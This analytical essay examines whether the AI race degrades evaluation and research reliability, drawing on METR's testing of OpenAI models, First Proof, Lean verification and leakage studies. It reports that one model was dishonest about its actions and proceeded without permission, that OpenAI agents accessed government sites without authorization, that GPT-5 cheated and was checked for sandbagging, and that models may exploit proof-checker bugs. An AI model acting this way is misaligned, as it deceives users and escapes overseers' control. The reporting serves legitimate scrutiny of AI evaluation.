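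The o3 test is the clearest case of a hurried evaluation that could have missed something. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that "higher performance" was possible with more elicitation effort. The scores were therefore lower limits on what o3 could do, as in the basic scaffold example. METR was open about this, so a careful reader would not have taken them for the model's maximum. The claim in some coverage that METR had less time for o3 than for o1 is unreliable, because All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* carries a later clarification about the testing times.

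When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also tried to check whether its test could be trusted. A model that deliberately did badly would look harmless, so METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely, and also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This is an improvement over reporting a score alone, though the checklist relies on the developer to answer accurately.

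The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that an imprecise measurement can still support a decision if the decision would be the same at either end of the plausible range. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, but thought this figure, called the time horizon, could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. METR still judged the model to be a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because it saw no critical changes in the model's design or training.

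METR had better access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still warned that its time-horizon result depended heavily on its own decisions about how to treat the data (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked some of the usual safeguards. Such a version helps because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or unwilling.

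Both reports carry a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The right to approve a report gives a company the opportunity to report selectively, even if it never does. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, of METR, listed what the published version left out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

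METR takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen. No developer could veto those reports, but they came too late to influence a launch. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 in March 2025, more than a month after the model's release.

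### What developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly review led by researchers at Stanford University, compares developers more systematically. It scores each company out of 100 for what it discloses about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model after release. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The reviewers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall in the average doesn't measure exactly how much secrecy increased.

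Scoring in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* can be strict. The reviewers gave OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data, although the company had written that the data for o3 and o4-mini included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. That description lists only broad sources, with no amounts and little about how OpenAI collected the material.

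A low score on the index is evidence only that information is missing. The reviewers check whether a developer has published something, without judging its accuracy or the quality of the tests. A company that runs excellent tests in secret could therefore score lower than one that describes a weak test in full.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) called "breakneck". The company planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on September 28 that it would not.

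The new model could complete more difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

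These tests found a problem, and OpenAI acted on it shortly before a planned launch. This is the best evidence against the view that a release date always takes priority over safety findings. It also shows the value of a baseline in safety testing. It is hard to say how much dishonesty is too much, but much easier to see that a model is less honest than the one already on sale. If a newer version can behave worse than an older one, developers should not assume that test results from an earlier checkpoint still apply.

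However, Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, and it came at an unusual time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Altman and other industry leaders were already calling for a slowdown, which probably made it easier to hold a model back. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but not how often they would do so when rivals are speeding up.

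### David Robinson's resignation

Five days later, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI because its culture was "broken". He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

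Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices, so he was blaming the pace and the culture more than any individual. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson also pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

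His testimony is strong evidence of haste but much weaker evidence that the 12 reports were wrong, because he does not allege in either news report that OpenAI published a false safety result. The failure he mentioned concerns how well OpenAI contained its models, not how accurately it measured them.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The second claim was plainly true, given the events of the previous two weeks. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, but it didn't say whether the people who write its safety reports have enough time.

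The deeper disagreement is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. The best argument for this approach comes from the rule of three. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million realistic trials without one. Users of a popular chatbot quickly make that many requests, including some that no tester would think of. Iterative deployment works well when failures are minor and easy to notice. Robinson objects that the failure that first reveals a problem in an advanced system could be a disaster that nobody can put right.

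## How much of the problem the race explains

Companies that made mistakes in a hurry might have made the same ones with plenty of time, so the race may not explain the earlier cases, even though several of the companies were plainly rushing and David Robinson blamed OpenAI's pace. If the race causes unreliable results, research practice should get worse as competition grows, be worse where competition is stronger, and improve when competition eases.

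Each of these comparisons can mislead on its own. AI research might get worse over a decade because thousands of beginners joined it, and the most competitive topics might also be the hardest. Combining them helps. Suppose that the share of papers with a weak baseline rose from 50% to 65% over five years in research on chatbots, and from 50% to 60% in a branch of machine learning that no company was racing to dominate. Ten of the 15 points would probably have occurred without the race, so the race could account for about five.

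Those numbers are invented, and existing studies don't provide real ones. The studies do show many of the same faults in earlier decades and in less competitive fields.

### Before companies raced to AGI

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes it as a small experiment with 250 words and six grammar rules. It still made the front pages, and one of the press reports Hutchins collected is about a "huge electronic 'brain'". According to History of Information, some participants said machine translation would be solved within three to five years, which encouraged governments to fund the research. Progress was much slower than they predicted.

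Four years later, the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems.

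Both demonstrations were real, but people drew conclusions from them that went far beyond the evidence. There was some competition in the background, since this was the Cold War and the translation project's organizers wanted government money, but no company was racing another to AGI.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott found similar faults in the research itself. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He called these names wishful mnemonics, because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that the code understood something. Mitchell thinks benchmark names cause the same trouble. When a program beats people on the General Language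 Understanding Evaluation, it is easy to write a headline saying that machines understand language.

McDermott also criticized researchers who describe a grand program and then admit that "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". Ireson-Paine, a programmer who recommended the essay 33 years later, writes that such researchers tend to list the first version's shortcomings, behave as if that were the same as writing the second version, and so discourage anyone else from writing it. Meta's Llama 4 ranking was loosely similar, since the score belonged to a program that users couldn't download.

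According to Ireson-Paine, McDermott blamed hacker culture combined with the field's need to explore weird ideas, not rivals. He also expected that people in other fields would have "equally bad faults".

This history shows that overclaiming began before the present race. It can't show whether the race made overclaiming more common, because critics remember the most embarrassing examples and nobody counted the modest announcements. The money at stake has certainly grown. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites an estimate that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. Comparing that growth with any change in bad practice would require a year-by-year count of the faults.

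### Leakage in other sciences

McDermott's guess about other fields can be tested, because many of them now use machine learning. A common error in those fields is data leakage, which gives a model information it wouldn't have in real use. If photographs of the same cow were in both the training and the test data, the cow program could score well by recognizing that cow's markings. Benchmark contamination is one form of leakage.

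Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe several other errors. In one study, researchers predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. In another, researchers made a claim about new patients but tested their model on patients who were also in the training data. Some researchers had no separate test data.

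Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for leakage and related errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The share of papers affected varied widely between reviews: 156 of 171 in a review of legal research, 39 of 50 in one review of radiology, and 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging.

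These rates can't be combined into an overall rate for science, because the reviews aren't a representative sample. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed some errors. Kapoor and Narayanan note in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that most of the fields are medical, probably because medical researchers check one another's work more. They think the total is a vast underestimate.

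The dates of the reviews on the list help show whether the race caused the problem. Of the 41 reviews, 24 came out before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They account for 321 of the 648 papers, or almost half. Competition to build AGI is very unlikely to explain the results of the oldest, a 2001 review of research on family relations in which all 15 papers lacked separate test data.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Two other teams reused filled-in data incorrectly, and the fourth used variables that partly stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan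 corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and the teams might not have found them even with another six months. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think such failures are a sign of carelessness. Narayanan has had several in his own work and expects more.

### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

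Weak baselines also appear in research that has little to do with the AI companies. Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, such as the Navier–Stokes equations. Standard programs for this are accurate but slow, and many researchers have tried to replace them with neural networks.

Speeds are hard to compare because a standard program can also run faster at lower accuracy. On a two-dimensional grid, halving the number of points in each direction leaves a quarter of the points and often allows time steps twice as long, in which case the program runs about eight times faster. A neural network that is eight times faster than the program on the fine grid, but only as accurate as the program on the coarse grid, is therefore no improvement.

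McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. They checked whether each comparison used equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was efficient for that equation. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. The baseline was weak in 60 of those 76 (79%). They judged 14 of the other comparisons fair and were unsure about two.

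They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven of the ten, the standard method won. The table gives five examples.

| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection (a flow carries something along) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
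| Burgers' equation (a simplified flow) | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, in another paper | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (often used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly well-known papers on simple problems for these reruns, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. But weak baselines were also common in little-known papers. The ten most cited papers in their list had hundreds of citations and the last ten had two at most, yet nine in each group had weak baselines.

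Their evidence of selective reporting is less convincing than it looks. They compared the 76 winning papers with a random sample of 60 papers on another neural-network method, which experts know to be slower than standard programs. Of the winning papers, 80% mentioned speed in the abstract, compared with 8% of the others. But only the first group was limited to papers that compared speeds somewhere. Just seven of the 60 papers in the second group reported their speed relative to standard methods, and five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract. The other 53 papers didn't report this comparison anywhere, which is stronger evidence than the difference between the abstracts.

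McGreivy and Hakim suggest several causes. Machine learning researchers often don't know which standard method is best for a given equation, and specialists in those methods publish few direct comparisons of them. Researchers also make many choices after seeing their results, and those choices tend to favor the new method. Career incentives contribute too, because academic promotion and well-paid jobs in industry can depend on the assumption that machine learning is useful for science.

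That last cause means that fluid dynamics is partly exposed to the AI boom, even if nobody in it is racing to AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that excitement about commercial AI spills over into other sciences. The four oldest reviews on their list are a cleaner comparison. They had found errors in 98 papers by 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

### Whether a vague goal makes things worse

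The race could still make research worse in a way that these fields would never experience, because its goal is unusually vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. Researchers don't agree on what AGI is.
2. Without a definition, they can't say which abilities a test should cover or which result would count as a failure.
3. They can therefore look at almost any improvement afterward and call it a step toward AGI.
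4. Such claims bring attention and money.
5. Pursuing AGI therefore makes existing bad science worse.

AI companies and their leaders define AGI differently. OpenAI's public definition concerns economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which AGI would mean systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) includes two more definitions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

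An old forecast illustrates the second and third steps. Mitchell records that in 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". The mid-2020s are now over. AI agents have proved a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, so some could say that Legg was right, while others could define human-level AI differently and say that he was wrong. By contrast, Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and everyone could see that it didn't.

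Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a shift from engineering claims to scientific ones. In one example, researchers built a model "capable of linking specific objects with more general visual context" and presented this as evidence of imagination. Salvaggio, a co-author, compares this with bridge building, where engineers succeed if the bridge holds but don't confirm that bridges understand gravity.

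The argument best explains claims like these, where the measurement may be fine but the interpretation goes too far. It explains much less about the other faults. Meta's choice among 27 chatbots, xAI's unequal attempts and the broken SWE-bench tasks all involved precise scores, and outsiders could find the faults partly because the claims were specific. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure whether papers that mention AGI are less reliable than papers that don't.

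### A map from an untrained network

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tested one of these interpretations in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark drew much attention with a paper on whether language models contain maps of the world. They gave a model the names of places, recorded the numbers inside its network, and fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that turned those numbers into latitude and longitude. The probe worked well enough to draw a recognizable map, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as a sign that the model had learned more than surface patterns.

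Altmeyer and colleagues tried a similar probe on a small network that had never been trained. They took places in ten countries and replaced each coordinate with

0.5 × coordinate + 0.5 × random noise.

They mixed these blurred coordinates with many irrelevant random numbers and fed the mixture through the network. A probe fitted to some of the places could then roughly predict where the others were. The network had only passed on, in scrambled form, information already in its input, and had learned nothing about geography.

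They found the same kind of structure in an even simpler method. Principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing data, reduced daily interest rates on US government debt to a few numbers. The first two closely tracked the average interest rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists find this useful but don't think the method understands the economy.

Their last test used an existing language model trained to classify Federal Reserve statements. A probe on this model could predict inflation to some extent. Altmeyer and colleagues then tested the probe on invented sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. It predicted higher inflation when the sentences described more birds and lower inflation when they described fewer, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. The model was apparently responding to the wording, not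 to anything about the economy.

These experiments show that a successful probe doesn't prove understanding, but they don't show that large language models lack it. The untrained network received blurred coordinates directly, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark gave only names, so their model must have learned the locations during training. The reduced response to birds also means the model may have partly distinguished them from prices.

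Altmeyer and colleagues blame a culture of "racing toward Big Outcome Statements" in companies and universities, but their experiments test only the claims, not the culture's influence on them. They also note that Gurnee and Tegmark revised their paper to make more careful claims after public criticism.

### Broad goals and successful predictions

Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that researchers can break a broad goal into tasks they can test. "Curing cancer" is also vague, but researchers can still run a good trial of one drug for one tumor. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Morris and colleagues to define levels of AGI, much as engineers define levels of driving automation, and admit that they can't rule out such a solution. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that words like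 "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. The first argument is about what AI research should aim for, so only the second bears on whether its results are reliable. Companies could avoid much of the hype by announcing the specific result without mentioning AGI.

Another reply is that critics have often dismissed as hype things that later happened. Thais wrote in 2024 that safe and reliable self-driving cars were still not imminent. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and that the company's analysis found they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Altmeyer and colleagues played down AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for geometry problems, partly because computers had been proving geometry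 theorems since the 1950s. Within three years AI was settling major open problems in mathematics.

This record should make people less confident when they predict what AI can't do, and sceptics need evidence for their forecasts too. But it doesn't make the earlier claims well supported. Musk's forecast for 2020 was wrong even though driverless taxis arrived later, and a benchmark score with a weak baseline is still unsound even if a better model comes out the following year.

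### Other explanations

Many AI researchers may not want to race to AGI. Salvaggio reports a survey of 475 researchers, published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The first result doesn't quite support Salvaggio's title, because a respondent who doubts scaling could still expect AGI soon by another route. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress, and a researcher with no interest in AGI can still hurry to publish before a rival. Still, the survey suggests that a shared desire to build AGI first doesn't fully explain poor practice in universities.

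One such explanation is the number of papers. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020. At four reviews per paper, those submissions would need at least 84,000 reviews. Experienced referees take years to train, so when a field grows this fast, a growing share of its papers goes to reviewers who may never have seen anyone catch a badly tuned baseline. Altmeyer and colleagues add that researchers have more reason to exaggerate when they compete with so many papers for attention. This happens even if no two of them are working on the same problem.

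Both cheap and expensive experiments can produce false improvements, even when a researcher has no rival. She can try dozens of settings and report the best if runs are cheap, or she may use a single random seed and skip the ablations if they are expensive. A race could plausibly worsen the second habit, because extra runs take time as well as money.

Researchers' weak training in statistics and experimental design probably best explains leakage. Testing a model on its own training data is a basic error, yet reviewers found studies with no separate test set in research on family relations in 2001 and in medical research in 2024. Thais cites surveys in which AI researchers often accepted a model's predictions without considering their uncertainty. More time would help such researchers only if they knew what to look for.

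Funding can also encourage exaggeration. Thais describes what Steve Rayner called the novelty trap, in which investors expect quick returns, so researchers overstate how new and how fast their work is. She also notes that in 2015 Baidu was caught cheating on the ImageNet benchmark to make exaggerated marketing claims. Baidu was competing with other companies, but over image recognition, years before ChatGPT.

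Secrecy is the cause most closely tied to the race, because companies hide their computing budgets from rivals. A company with no rivals would have less reason to hide them, although it might still want to avoid embarrassment.

Some of these causes are also partly effects of the race. Competition between companies draws in money, the money draws in students and researchers, and their papers overwhelm the referees. To that extent the race contributed to the careless papers, but slowing it down wouldn't quickly improve them, because the crowded conferences and gaps in training would remain.

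### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the race makes results less reliable varies in strength. Theoretical models show that it could, studies of other fields show that competition has had this effect there, and a single case in AI shows that it may have happened once. Only measurements within AI can show how often it happens.

| Grade | Evidence that the race lowers reliability | Evidence against, or limits |
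|---|---|---|
| Theory | In race models, a researcher who fears a rival stops checking sooner | The same models reward checking if others expose errors |
| Analogy | Hill and Stein's protein structures were worse where competition was stronger | Many AI results are much cheaper to check, and leakage and weak baselines are common without a race to AGI |
| Case | OpenAI shortened its safety testing as rivals released models | OpenAI had its unit-distance proof checked first, and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra |
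| Measurement within AI | Large studies count weak baselines, leaked questions and faulty tests | These studies don't compare the faults with how close a rival was |

The most important limitation is that the good measurements of poor practice and the good evidence of race pressure come from different studies. There is a fairly strong case that the race affects when companies announce results, how long they test and what they disclose, because insiders have described those decisions and given competition as a reason. The case that it causes weak baselines or leakage is much weaker.

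A better study would measure both competitive pressure and reliability for the same results. Researchers could list every benchmark score and comparison that a group of companies published over several years, then retest each one under fair conditions. They would also record how soon before or after each result a rival released a competing model. Because some companies are always more careful than others, they could then compare results that the same company published under high and low pressure.

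The study would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of results fail a retest under low pressure and 30% fail under high pressure. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.1² ≈ 290

results in each group, or 580 altogether. They would also have to decide what to do with results that nobody can retest. Leaving them out would hide much of the harm if companies disclose less when they are under pressure.

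Another difficulty is that companies choose their release dates. A company with a strong, well-tested model may decide to launch it right after a rival's, and its careful results would then appear to come from high pressure. A surprise, such as the false rumor that sent OpenAI after the Millennium problems, would make a better test because the company couldn't have planned for it. Researchers might also be able to test the effect of lower pressure by comparing OpenAI's results before and after its September 2026 pause in training with those of companies that kept training.

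## What catches false or inflated results

Until someone runs such a study, readers depend on existing checks. Premise 4, that these checks don't make up for haste, is true of some kinds of result but not others. Volunteers can confirm an enormous mathematical proof in a day, but nobody outside a company can check a score from a model it hasn't released.

### First Proof, with companies running their own tests

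Eleven mathematicians launched First Proof in February 2026. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, reported that they were frustrated with AI companies that claimed mathematical results without being open about how they got them. The team chose ten lemmas, minor theorems on the way to larger ones, that its members had proved but not published, so a model was unlikely to have seen the proofs. They posted the problems on February 5 and revealed their solutions on February 14.

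The team itself also tested AI models on the problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only those of problems 9 and 10 were correct. Keeping the answers secret had also been difficult. A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed, and an archived copy of one author's website contained a sketch of a proof for problem 1, although the models still failed on that problem.

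OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct", and mathematicians pointed out possible gaps almost at once. Six days later, OpenAI said that it now believed its proof of problem 2 was wrong, and that at least five others were probably right. It also said that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

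This first batch exposed a false proof within a week, even though nobody formally graded the answers, because OpenAI had published complete arguments and experts were eager to read them. But the design couldn't show how much a model had done alone. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that Google's Aletheia system seemed to have solved six problems, one of them disputed, with "absolutely no human intervention", which nobody could verify.

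Together, OpenAI and Google solved as many as eight problems at least partially, while people using public models solved three between them. The companies may have had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for a chatbot would want to know which. *First Proof* (2026) had warned that its list of questions was not yet a benchmark.

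### The second batch, with the organizers in charge

For the second batch, the organizers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the changes.

| | First batch (February 2026) | Second batch (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | The participants | The organizers |
| Systems allowed | Any, including unreleased models | Public models, alone or inside open-source software |
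| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours, with no further prompting |
| Human help | Nobody could rule it out | Almost impossible |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Grading | Online discussion | Two or three experts per solution, who didn't know which system wrote it |
| Best system | Six problems, one disputed | Six or seven problems |
| Solved by at least one system | Up to eight problems | Seven problems |

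Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days and graded 39 solutions as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. A gap was minor only if the referee felt sure that a specialist could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. This rule is reasonable but leaves room for judgment, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven".

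That system was ProofCouncil, which academics built mainly on top of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It cost $3,186 to run, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five problems for $117. A report that gave only the scores would not show that ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much to solve one to three more problems.

The referees also noticed missing credit, which wasn't formally assessed in the first batch. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. In places they followed it line by line, including the labels on his diagrams. Two of the solutions did not cite the paper. Because the proofs were correct, only a reader who knew the literature would have seen anything wrong.

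The design has two limits. Before choosing the problems, the organizers tried them on several strong public models for up to 30 minutes each, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. This kept out easy problems, but it also means the scores don't show what share of ordinary lemmas AI can prove. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers also turned down offers to test companies' internal models. They wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could use. This excluded Aletheia and the unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) noted in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. OpenAI's unit-distance and Navier–Stokes proofs also came from unreleased models, so a test like this wouldn't have covered the systems behind the year's most dramatic announcements.

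First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It discloses these donations and doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors. It also published the solutions, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can check for favoritism.

A third batch followed in October. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in June. Astra's run cost $36. Wrong answers now lost points, so leaving a problem blank could score better than guessing. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted only five answers, and three were right.

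The rise from five to seven is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If each batch is a random sample of similar problems, the change of 20 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 21. This round also allowed longer human proofs, up to 12 pages, so the problems may have been harder. Organizing such a test takes months. Testing and grading took less than two weeks, but the results still came out more than a month after OpenAI released Astra, too late to influence coverage of its launch.

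### What Lean guarantees

Referees get tired and can miss things, while Lean checks every step of a formal proof using a small central program called the kernel. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this check goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a professor or from a chatbot that found it by random trial and error.

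If the kernel works properly, a proof it accepts guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may differ from the one announced. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model writes a formal version but leaves out the requirement that the second number be prime. The theorem is then trivial, because every even number above 2 is 2 plus another positive whole number, as in 10 = 2 + 8. Lean would accept the proof even if the model had named the theorem "goldbach", and that name would be a modern case of McDermott's wishful mnemonics.

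The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how people can guard against false or inflated results. Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four criteria from a post on the mathematics blog Xena.

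| Question | What the volunteers did | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted | The theorem could be easier than the famous one |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file | Parts of the proof could be missing or broken |
| Does it prove that statement? | Compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, using two independent programs | The code could quietly redefine a term |
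| Is the proof valid? | Ran several independent checkers on the exported proof | A bug in Lean could let a false step through |

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, and that AI models may exploit such faults. Two of the checkers used in the Riemann case have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. One independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to a log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

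The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check in this way, because a vetted formal statement already existed and many people wanted to help. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had neither advantage. More than five weeks after their release, Xena wrote that nobody had systematically run the tests on them, although about 45% came with some Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena estimated that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

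The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal proof because a single wrong sign caused all three withdrawals. More than half of the papers lacked Lean code, so a single error would probably have been in one of them even if Lean made no difference. The way Lean works is a better argument for it than this record.

Lean also can't make people understand a proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Within a week there was a 76,000-line version, which Rubinstein (2026) checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading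 that version at the same speed would take about 21 hours, though understanding it would take far longer.

A formal proof also doesn't show how many other attempts failed, but researchers can report that separately. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports in its abstract that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If the agent spent $300 on every problem it tried, the average cost per solution was nearly $12,000.

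### Why most claims about AI can't have a formal proof

To test whether one model writes better code than its rival, someone has to choose the tasks, run both models, and judge whether the results would carry over to other tasks, because the claim doesn't follow from any axioms. A proof assistant such as Lean could confirm that 390 passes out of 500 is 78%, but not that the 500 tasks resemble a programmer's job or that the model hadn't seen the answers.

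Safety claims are even harder to verify, because they cover every request a user might send, and nobody can precisely define a harmful answer for all of them. Some AI research does produce theorems, such as a limit on how many steps an algorithm needs, but the time the algorithm saves on a real computer still has to be measured.

The best check in AI covers results that mathematicians could, in principle, check by hand. A company's correct proofs are not a reason to trust its benchmark scores more.

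### Retesting released and unreleased models

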